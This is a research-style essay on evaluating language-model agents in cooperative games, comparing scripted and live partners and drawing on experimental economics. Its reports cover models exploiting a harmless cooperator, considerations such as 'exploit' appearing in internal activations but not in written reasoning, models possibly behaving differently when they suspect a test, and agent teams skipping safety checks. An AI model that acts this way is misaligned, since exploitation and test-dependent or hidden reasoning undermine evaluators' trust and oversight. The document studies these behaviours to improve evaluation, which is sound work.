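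Wolski and colleagues, following Forkel and colleagues, avoid the problem by using each seed in only one pairing within a version. In the example, this leaves four separate pairs and a standard error of 8.7. They argue that it also prevents weak seeds from having too much influence. In one of their versions, three of the eight seeds were weak, which would affect 36 of the 56 cells in a full table, or 64%. But if the evaluator forms four pairs at random, 64% of them will also contain a weak seed on average. Using separate pairs therefore makes the standard error easy to calculate but doesn't reduce the average influence of weak seeds. Since the evaluator has usually run all the pairs anyway, it is better to average over all of them, estimate s_g and s_r with Kenny's method, and calculate the standard error from the formula.

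## What the tested agent believes about its partner

An agent acts on what it believes about its partner, so even a fair average over many pairings doesn't explain why it treated a partner as it did. The agent may treat a person and a script differently when both make the same moves. It may also misjudge which rule a script follows, or suspect that the situation is a test. Experimental economists faced these problems long before anyone tested language models, because they also paired the people they studied with programs.

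### Why people give money to computers

In a *public goods game*, each member of a group divides some money between a private account and a common pool. The experimenter enlarges the pool and shares it equally among the members. Each contribution helps the group but returns less to the contributor than they put in. People usually contribute a lot at first and less as the game goes on, and economists disagree about how much of this giving comes from kindness and how much from misunderstanding the game.

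Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion by removing everyone who could benefit from kindness. In the ordinary version, 20 students played ten rounds in groups of four, with 50 tokens each per round. A token was worth one cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to each of the four members if the student contributed it. Another 32 students each played with three computers, which together contributed as much as three average people had in the same round of the ordinary version. These students knew that their partners were computers and that nothing they did would change the computers' contributions. Before each decision, they learned how much the computers would contribute.

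Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban attributed all contributions in the game with computers to confusion, since no other participant could gain from them. On that assumption, confusion accounts for 54% of contributions in the game with people.

This calculation is valid only if people are equally confused in both versions, and the results by round make that doubtful. Contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers and from 62% to 51% with people, so the difference between the versions, which is supposed to measure social motives, grew from 16 to 37 percentage points. Kindness may have more than doubled, but students may also have learned faster with computers, because knowing the others' contributions in advance makes the game simpler. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the simpler game could make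 their estimate of confusion too low. They add that the estimate could be too high if students wanted to save the experimenter money, wanted to avoid looking greedy, or disbelieved the instructions.

Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) instead kept people confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning among these confused people explained 41% of the change in contributions over time in the standard game. They treat that figure as a lower bound, while Houser and Kurzban had attributed the entire decline in contributions to falling confusion.

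A much larger experiment also found that people gave money to computers. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) had 616 people in Switzerland make one decision with computers that played at random, then play nine rounds with people, then make another decision with computers. Participants knew that their decisions with computers had no financial effect on anyone else. Even so, 82% contributed something the first time, and the average contribution was 41% of the money available. The second time, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on what feedback people had seen in between.

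That feedback also affected the rounds with people. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only what others had contributed. If disappointment with selfish partners caused the decline, contributions should have fallen further in the groups that saw what others contributed. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 public goods games.

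Confusion doesn't seem to explain everything, though. At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Of the 153 people who correctly answered no, 75 (49%) had just contributed to a pool shared with computers, compared with 77% of the other participants. Either the question misses some kinds of confusion, or many people who understand the payoffs contribute for another reason.

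### Confusion or social habit

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers as when they play with people. Some match what the others contribute, and some contribute nothing. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the people in such experiments match the computers' contributions. A concern for fairness can't easily explain why people match computers, so it may not explain why they match each other either.

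One objection is that people carry social habits over to computers. Someone used to contributing a fair share may do so automatically, even while understanding that it lowers their earnings. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and then compared how they played with human partners and with computers. People contributed significantly more with human partners, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason people contribute with computers.

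Two published replies dispute how well the training worked. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that only 4% of participants in the second experiment failed Wang and colleagues' comprehension question, while 74% failed the one that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. The newer question stated what the others had contributed and asked for the most profitable response, while the older one asked whether that response depends on the others' contributions. A person who wrongly thinks that contributing will influence the others in the same round could pass the newer question and fail the older one.

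Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object in the second reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, that no comparison group received the usual, shorter training. They also cite an experiment in which people playing with computers contributed less when the instructions described contributions as donations instead of investments. The word "investment" may have made contributing sound profitable. By contrast, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling people which strategies maximise individual and group income had no statistically significant effect on their contributions.

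Both explanations are probably partly right, so contributions to computers reflect habit and concern for appearances as well as confusion. An evaluator who tells a language model that its partner is a script faces the same problem. The model may keep cooperating for reasons other than concern for the partner, or it may stop because it reasonably infers that nobody would benefit.

### When people know that the partner is a machine

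March (2019) reviewed 90 experiments with computer players in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*; a journal version appeared in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*. People generally behaved more selfishly and rationally with computers than with other people. They often learned to exploit the computers, even ones that reacted to their choices, although sophisticated programs sometimes beat them.

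These changes can't all be due to the partner's identity. About half of the studies used computers that played an equilibrium strategy, and most told participants in detail what the computers would do. A person who knows the partner's rule has less to guess and may play better for that reason alone. In one experiment that March describes, mispricing in an artificial asset market fell by half when a single person traded with computers known to play the equilibrium strategy. In another, on matching in markets, the computers copied the choices of earlier human participants, and people behaved no differently with 39 of these computers than with 39 other people.

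Expecting a computer can change how people behave even when none is present. March describes an experiment in which traders in an all-human market produced smaller price bubbles when they thought computers might be taking part. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more when they had a higher chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat. This is partly strategic, because a selfish player who may be facing tit-for-tat can gain from a reputation for cooperating.

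More recent experiments use language models as partners. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game in which three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Low numbers make sense for players who expect the others to reason carefully. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models cited the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their tendency to cooperate. Both models actually chose 50, so any number below 50 would have won.

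The students got no feedback between decisions, so they could react only to the description of their opponents. But they all played against the models last, and the extra time to think may account for some of the difference. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, people who received no feedback still cut their contributions to computers by 9 percentage points.

People can also expect the same behaviour from two partners and treat them differently. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found in nine experiments that people cooperated less with AI agents than with humans. According to the summary in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but felt less guilt about exploiting it. An evaluator therefore has to consider both what the tested agent expects its partner to do and whether it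 thinks the partner can be wronged.

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. People cooperated with it in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with GPT-5.2. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2.

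The two kinds of partner also behaved differently. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. If a partner never defects, a person who would have retaliated looks the same as an unconditional cooperator. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge this limit on their strategy estimates. Using one script under two labels would avoid this problem, because the partner would follow the same rule in both conditions.

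### How a language model infers its partner's rule

Language models must also guess what rule their partner follows, but researchers can observe much more of how they do it. In the study cited earlier, in which a model started defecting against an unconditional cooperator, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 with each of five partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, one played at random, one followed tit-for-tat, and one followed grim trigger. The prompt gave the payoffs and recent moves but did not name the game or the partner's rule.

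The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of the five rules the partner was following, and whether to cooperate or defect. They took the probability the model gave to each answer as a measure of its belief or intended action. They kept these questions out of the game itself. The table shows the results before the model began reasoning and after it finished.

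| Partner's rule | Rule identified, before reasoning | Rule identified, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

With the partner that always cooperated, the model defected more as it recognised the rule. The average probability of the correct rule rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.92. In one game, the model concluded in round 14 that the partner had cooperated whatever the model did. It switched to defecting within about five more sentences and did not reconsider.

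The result was the opposite against tit-for-tat, where reasoning made the model's play worse. Between the first and last ten rounds, the average probability of the correct rule fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong rule, the model had given the correct one as its answer earlier in its reasoning.

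The agent could see only the last ten rounds, which contributed to this mistake. Only the partner's opening move distinguished tit-for-tat from constant defection, and the agent could no longer see that move from round 12 on. Showing all 30 rounds would have kept this evidence visible with almost no downside.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for words that the model's internal activations made likely, whether or not it wrote them. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in the readout but not in the written reasoning. An evaluator who relies on the written reasoning may therefore miss part of what the model was considering.

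These results come from one fairly small model, and larger models may identify partners better. The results show that beliefs usually settled before actions did, but not that the beliefs caused the actions. To test causation, researchers would have to change a belief and see whether the action changed.

### What a defection rate then measures

The same history can call for opposite actions depending on the partner's rule. Under the rules in the prompt, each game had a 70% chance of continuing after every round. The next table shows the points a model could expect from then on, calculated from that probability and the usual payoffs.

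| Visible history | Partner's rule | Always cooperate from now on | Always defect from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only mutual cooperation | Always cooperate | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Only mutual cooperation | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Only mutual defection | Tit-for-tat | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Only mutual defection | Always defect, or grim trigger | 0 | 3.3 |

Suppose both players have been defecting, and the model considers cooperating once to see whether the partner responds. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the model can then earn 7.0 points instead of 3.3. Otherwise it loses 1 point and returns to defecting. Cooperating once is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 21%. A model that is nearly certain that the partner always defects will keep defecting, even if it would return to cooperation with a partner that reciprocates.

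A model's cooperation rate therefore depends on both what it believes about its partner and how it acts on each belief. In this invented example, two models each play with a tit-for-tat partner, and each model believes either that the partner reciprocates or that it always defects.

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the partner reciprocates | 45% of rounds | 95% of rounds |
| Cooperates when it recognises this | 90% | 45% |
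| Cooperates when it thinks the partner always defects | 5% | 5% |
| Observed cooperation | 43% | 43% |

J is willing to cooperate but often misjudges its partner, while K judges its partner correctly but still cooperates less than half the time. If the evaluator told both models the partner's rule and both believed it, J would cooperate in 90% of rounds and K in 45%.

The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested defected against an unconditional cooperator that it had correctly identified, so misjudgement does not explain the defections. But the researchers called the partner a "fixed opponent" in the prompt and asked which action "best serves your long-run interest". This wording told the model to look after itself and hinted that the partner might be a program. The defections show that the model will take advantage of a harmless partner under those conditions, but not how it would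 treat a person who stood to lose something.

### Changing only the description of the partner

An evaluator can test how the model's beliefs about its partner affect its behavior by describing the partner as a person, another AI, a copy of the tested model, or a fixed program, while keeping the script and payoffs the same. The partner should play a fixed sequence, or the model should continue from fixed histories, so that the partner's moves are the same under every description.

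One sentence about the partner can reverse a finding. In the forgiveness test by Akata and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 cooperated again only after being told that the other player could make mistakes, so its apparent refusal to forgive depended at least partly on how it interpreted the defection.

Each label also gives the tested model strategic information. Calling the partner a copy implies that it will probably make the same choice as the model. If the chance of this is s in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the model's expected score is 3s given that it cooperates and 5 − 4s given that it defects. Cooperation looks better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because the model's choice does not cause the copy's choice. But a purely selfish model could accept the argument, so extra cooperation with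 a supposed copy isn't necessarily a sign of goodwill.

Labeling the partner "human" suggests that somebody gains or loses from the outcome. The evaluator can separate this suggestion from the label's other associations by stating who benefits from the partner's points. March describes a public goods experiment in which contributions rose when other participants received the money that the computer players earned. An evaluator could similarly tell the tested model that its partner is a program whose points determine how much a charity receives, provided this is true.

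### Whether the model notices the test

A model may also work out that no real partner exists and that an evaluator is watching. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that readouts of their model's internals repeatedly contained "strategy", "behavior" and a Chinese phrase meaning "some players", which they take as a sign that the model recognised an economic game. This does not show that the model recognised an evaluation, and neither of the questions they put to it was about being tested.

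The prompt did contain a strong clue. It gave the round number and said that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Under that rule, only 1% of games reach round 14 and about one in 31,000 reaches round 30, yet every game lasted 30 rounds. A model that did this arithmetic late in a game would have good reason to doubt the instructions. It is unknown whether this model did, but a more capable one might. An evaluator could easily remove the clue by drawing the length of each game from the stated probability.

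Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises the test in 60% of runs and cooperates in 95% of those and 55% of the others. The evaluator would observe 79% cooperation, although a model that never suspected a test might cooperate only 55% of the time. Sorting runs by whether the model mentions a test doesn't reliably reveal this difference, because the model may notice a test without saying so, and the runs where it mentions one may differ in other ways.

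Randomly varying the clues that might reveal the test works better. The evaluator can run the same script with and without the textbook payoffs, the round counter and the word "opponent", then compare the model's behaviour. A change could mean that the model noticed the test or simply that it understood the task differently, so the evaluator still has to find out which. If behaviour stays the same, those clues probably matter little, although the script may contain others.

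### Remedies and what they cost

Telling the tested agent exactly what rule its partner follows removes the most uncertainty. It would separate models J and K, and March found that most experiments with computer players do this. But the agent then does not have to work out whom it is dealing with, as it would have to in real use. March also warns that participants may mistake the described strategy for a recommendation and copy it. Announcing the partner's next move, as Houser and Kurzban did in effect, turns a simultaneous game into one in which the partner moves first.

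Withholding the partner's identity keeps the situation closer to ordinary use. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people unknowingly played with extortionate or generous programs. People who thought they were facing a person had a reason to resist extortion even when doing so left them worse off, which they might not have had with a known program. However, the evaluator doesn't know what each participant believed, and two models may make different assumptions about their partner.

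A false label would control what the model assumes about its partner only if the model believed the label. March excluded studies that deceived participants, following the usual rule in experimental economics. A truthful compromise is to state the odds, as in the experiment where people knew their chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer. For example, an evaluator could tell a model that half of its partners are scripts and half are other models, and then run both. Half of the runs would lack a scripted partner, but every model would have the same accurate information.

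Asking the tested agent what it believes about its partner shows whether a low cooperation rate comes from misjudging that partner. With people, the question can change the answer. Burton-Chellew and Guérin chose not to ask participants what they expected of their groupmates, because the question might have prompted them to match contributions they would otherwise not have thought about. With a language model, the evaluator can avoid disturbing the game by asking in a separate copy of the conversation and then discarding it, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues did. The list of possible answers can still suggest ideas to the copy, however. A forced choice between five rules also hides uncertainty when several fit the history equally well, so the list should include "can't tell".

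Varied and noisy scripts are harder to recognise, and some noise also gives the agent useful evidence. If a tit-for-tat partner cooperates after 10% of the agent's defections, the chance that ten rounds in a row show only mutual defection falls from 100% to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Raising the rate to 20% reduces this to 11% but makes defecting more profitable. With noise, two tested agents no longer see the same moves unless the evaluator reuses the same random draws for both, and the evaluator needs more runs to estimate each response.

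Human-like conversation makes a partner more believable, but it can change behaviour more than the partner's rule does. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a single exchange of messages before each game raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points. If a language model writes the messages, the evaluator loses control over what the partner says. Fixed lines preserve that control, and Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier study in which pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines. An evaluator who uses fixed lines also needs to run the same script without them to measure their effect. Human-like delays slow every run and matter only if the tested model can see the time, for instance from timestamps.

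Evaluators can also remove the partner from the description entirely. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* describes an experiment in which participants' payoffs followed the rules of a public goods game with random virtual players, but they knew nothing about the game. A language model could likewise choose amounts to put into an unexplained process and see only what comes back. If it chose the same amounts as it did with a described partner, its apparent generosity would need no social explanation. But the black box also hides the payoff rules, so a difference between the two versions could come from the missing rules, the missing partner, or both. A third version that states the rules but mentions no partner would separate these explanations.

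## Checking the result against groups of live agents

A scripted partner keeps the same rule for the whole game. In a *live group*, every member adapts to the others, so each agent helps produce the behaviour it then responds to. One agent can therefore do better than another with scripted partners but worse in a live group, even if both tests are accurate.

### From a response curve to a live pair

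Suppose agent A cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8q when its partner cooperates at rate q, and agent B with probability 0.4 + 0.4q. If they respond only to the partner's last move, A cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection, while B cooperates 80% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection. With a partner that always cooperates, A cooperates at a rate of 0.9 and B at 0.8, so A looks more cooperative.

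Two copies of an agent settle at the cooperation rate q where each responds to a partner cooperating at rate q by cooperating at the same rate. For A, q = 0.1 + 0.8q, so q = 0.50. For B, q = 0.4 + 0.4q, so q = 0.67. When one copy of A defects, the other usually retaliates, and the defections spread. B retaliates less, so its pairs recover sooner.

In general, copies of an agent with the curve a + bq settle at a/(1 − b), provided b is between 0 and 1. If an evaluator overestimates A's cooperation by 0.02 at every value of q, the prediction for two copies of A will be 0.10 too high, while the same error for B makes the prediction only 0.03 too high. Evaluators therefore need more precise measurements of agents that respond strongly to their partners.

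A short live game may not show the difference. If both copies cooperate in the first round, A's pairs average 72.3% cooperation over ten rounds and B's average 72.2%. By the tenth round, though, cooperation has fallen to 57% in A's pairs and 67% in B's.

The calculation assumes that the agent's response changes linearly with how often its partner cooperates. Partners that always cooperate or always defect test only the two extremes, so an evaluator needs partners that cooperate at intermediate rates to check this assumption. A real agent may also respond to more than its partner's last move, for example by working out what rule the partner follows.

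### The same prompt change with scripts and with live partners

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested the same prompt changes with scripted partners and with live agents. Their models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma either with four scripted partners (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect) or with a copy of themselves. Each model received a *persona*, a short description of the character it should play, in this case a strategic player who wants a high long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote the persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, with nearly the same content.

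In live play, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the team's later and fuller study, reports a drop of 75.2 points, from 98.2% to 23.0%. The next table shows this study's results for all four models. Each number is the size of the change in cooperation from plain prose, in percentage points. For the scripts, it is the average size over the four partners.

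| Model | Bulleted list, scripts | Bulleted list, live pair | Table, scripts | Table, live pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The bulleted list had a much larger effect in live play than with scripted partners for three models, and a smaller effect for DeepSeek. The slope b of an agent's response curve could explain the larger effects. If a prompt change lowers an agent's cooperation by the same amount at every partner cooperation rate q, it lowers the cooperation of two copies playing each other by 1/(1 − b) times that amount. Gemini's effects grew about fivefold, as they would with a slope of 0.8, but nobody measured its slope.

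The order of the formats also changed. With scripts, GPT-5.2 cooperated most with the prose persona, less with the list and least with the table. In live pairs, the table produced almost as much cooperation as the prose, and the list produced far less. An evaluator who had used the scripted results to choose between the list and the table for live agents would have picked the list and gotten much less cooperation.

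Something besides the partner's behaviour probably differed between the two modes. Ye and colleagues report that, with a partner that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose. Defecting against this partner earns exactly 2 points more than cooperating, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table, including the first, and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. But in the later study's live games, pairs with the table cooperated 97% of the time, so most of these agents must have cooperated in the first round, before seeing a move from their partner.

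The two papers report nearly the same live gap, so their runs are probably comparable. If so, the partner's moves can't explain the different openings, but the prompts might. At least in the experiments on how to display past rounds, the scripted version calls the partner "opponent" and the live version calls it "other agent". GPT-5.2 may also have given unreadable answers in the scripted games, and the software records such answers as defections. Comparing first moves is an easy way to catch these problems, because any systematic difference in first moves must come from the set-up.

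A measure can also miss the behaviour that matters to a group. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* simulates a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation post messages and respond to one another. When the researchers rewrote the personas from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as replying or staying silent, 99.7% of the time, but chose the same agent to respond to in only 55.1% of decisions. The true agreement is higher, because decisions with no target in either version count as disagreements. Replies and reposts between agents with different opinions became 5 percentage points more common, and the network became less divided. A scripted test that recorded only whether the agent replied would have shown almost no effect.

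### Whether games predict teamwork

Even a good prediction about one game may not apply to other kinds of work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models in six economic games and then had the same models do scientific work in teams. For each project, four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset and wrote a report, sharing a single computing budget. The researchers ran 17,388 projects. A language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

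The table shows the average change in a report's score associated with a model scoring one standard deviation higher on a game measure. The estimates control for the other games, the model's size, whether it is a reasoning model, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. They also control for features of the project, such as the task, budget and team size.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
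|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributions to avoid a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawals from a fund for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from a common pool when players can fine one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributions to the player's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

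The 95% intervals exclude zero for all of these estimates except +0.043, but they are probably much too narrow. Game behaviour varies only between models, and the analysis uses 11 model-level measures to explain the results of 41 models. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so it treats many projects by one model as independent evidence about that model's disposition, which is the same mistake as counting 200 runs with one partner as 200 partners.

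The signs of the estimates are also hard to interpret. Taking from a common pool is associated with much higher quality in one game and much lower quality in a nearly identical one. The two estimates mostly cancel, so a model one standard deviation above average in both games would gain only 0.13 in quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to punishment explains the contrast, but including two closely related measures in one regression can easily produce the same pattern.

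Larger withdrawals for team production are associated with lower scores on all three outcomes, making them the most consistent predictor. But players need the money to do good work, so withdrawing it isn't simply greedy. If all ten withdraw the same whole number of units, production fails at 5 and succeeds at 6. Low withdrawals may therefore reflect restraint, or too little investment for anyone to succeed.

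One result comes closer to testing whether more cooperative play in the games leads to better scientific work. Prompting the models to think about what other players believe and want moved their play closer to the best result for the group. In the science teams, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by only 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

Ten copies of a model played the games together, with no scripted partners, and copies of the same model then formed the science teams. The study gives some evidence that quick group games can help screen models for a team of copies. Running all six games once took about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one project. But the study can't show that a scripted test predicts how a live group will perform. An evaluator could usefully test this on the 41 models by measuring their response curves with scripts and checking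 whether the curves predict the game results.

### Partners trained to imitate people

For many agents, the most important live partners are people, who are expensive to recruit and whose play varies from game to game. A common substitute is a model trained by *behavioural cloning* to predict what a person would do next. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built such partners for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

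The researchers started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a website for Hanabi enthusiasts. Simple clones were brittle. When they played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. The researchers then improved the clones by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the clone's original choices, which reduced zero scores to 0.34% of games or less.

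Dizdarević and colleagues tested the improved partners on human games held out of training to check that they still played like people. The partners' top choice matched the person's move 63% of the time in two-player games and about 43% in three-player games, a few points below the simple clones. The partners also gave hints about as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played.

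These checks use positions from games between people. An unfamiliar AI partner may create positions that people rarely reach, where the imitator has much less human data to draw on. Its training data may also leave out people's worst games, since none of the 3,079 games that the researchers released scored below 13 out of 25. Everyone in the data used some version of the website's shared conventions, so the imitator represents that community better than it represents beginners.

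The researchers keep the test partners and most of the data private. A developer has to register an evaluation in advance and then gets a key for a single run of 1,000 games. Without these restrictions, developers could train directly against the test partners and learn their quirks.

Access to related data can make a large difference to scores. One method clones human play, then trains an agent to do as well as possible with the clone. In two-player games, agents trained this way scored 19.41 with the test partners when the clone came from the small public dataset, and 22.59 when it came from the full one. In three-player games, the scores were 11.89 and 18.80.

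More data probably taught the agents more about how people play. But the researchers also built the test partners from clones trained on the full dataset, so some of the gain may come from training with a partner similar to the test partner. Only games with people could show how much of the gain is real, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave those to future work. An agent trained without human data scored 21.04 in the two-player game, so an agent can score highly with a human imitator without learning to imitate people itself.

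A single clone also tends to average the behavior of different players. If half of players always go left and half always go right, a clone with no memory goes left half the time at every turn, which no actual player does. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, argue that simulated people usually cover too few of the ways real people play. Their model compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers that describes the player's style, then uses the list to predict the player's moves. Giving the model new lists produces new partners. Agents trained with these partners did better with real people in Overcooked than agents from several earlier methods.

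That result supports using more varied partners for training, and perhaps for testing too, but it doesn't show that scores with simulated people rank agents correctly. The best direct evidence for that is still the small Overcooked comparison of five training methods described earlier.

Another approach builds human limits into simulated partners instead of using human data. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, two players land a spacecraft together, one using the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners react 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average, hold each input for at least 80 milliseconds and miss small changes in speed or angle. Early results suggest that these limits make them play more like people, but a study with human players is still only planned.

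### Agents that check less in a team

Besides changing how much an agent cooperates, live partners can change whether it takes responsibility for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two conflicting goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

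A single agent did the whole job. In each team, a project manager split the same job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The table shows how many fewer sepsis cases the teams' programs caught than the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Shortfall of the team |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
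| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall there, 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. Neither a model's solo performance nor its shortfall on one task would have predicted how its team did on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, and accounting for the three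 behaviours reduced this gap by 84%, to 4 points. On the recommender, the reduction was only 16% and not statistically significant.

These percentages don't establish the cause, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the outcome may still have influenced which evidence it picked out.

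The drop in checking per agent is probably large. If a single agent performs the test in 90% of runs, nine agents who decide independently would each need to test in only 23% of runs for at least one of them to test in 90%.

But the coders also had a narrower assignment than the single agent, so they may have been following instructions rather than relying on one another. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change any file, the share of cases the teams caught was 26 points higher than for ordinary teams. They did better still when the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

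An evaluator could use scripted colleagues to separate the two explanations. The evaluator could give the tested agent one part of the program, plant a fault in a scripted colleague's part, and see whether the agent tests the whole program and reports the fault. Changing the number of colleagues and the agent's assignment one at a time would then distinguish the effect of company from the effect of a narrow role.

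A third version could vary how often the colleagues say they have run the test themselves. For example, an agent might check with probability 0.9 when alone and 0.9 − 0.8q when its colleague checks at rate q. Two copies of this agent would each settle at a rate of 0.5. If they decide independently, at least one of them checks 75% of the time, so the pair would miss more faults than one agent working alone. Testing the agent only by itself would not reveal this.

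### Predicting a live group and testing the prediction

The simplest way to test whether a scripted result applies to live groups is to use it to predict results in some of those groups. The evaluator needs the tested agent, a comparison agent and several possible live partners.

1. Measure the response curve of every agent with scripted partners, including partners that cooperate only some of the time. Use the same prompt and task as in the live games.
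2. Calculate what should happen in each live group, and record the predictions and their margins of error before running any of the groups.
3. Put the tested agent in one seat of each group and run the task repeatedly. Then put the comparison agent in the same seat and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Compare the agent's behaviour, and the group's result, with the predictions.

If the tested agent's curve is a₁ + b₁q and its partner's is a₂ + b₂q, the tested agent should settle at (a₁ + b₁a₂)/(1 − b₁b₂). The next table gives predictions for agents A and B from the start of this section.

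| Live partner | Partner's curve | A should cooperate | B should cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.7 + 0.2q | 79% | 74% |
| Moderate | 0.3 + 0.5q | 57% | 65% |
| Harsh | 0.6q | 19% | 53% |

A should be ahead of B with the generous partner and behind with the other two, because A cooperates more than B only when its partner cooperates over 75% of the time. A single live group would test very little of this, even if run many times, and its result could seem to contradict the scripted one when both are right. In the Concordia contest, the agent that led with the organisers' partners came last in the final round, which shows that such reversals can happen with real agents.

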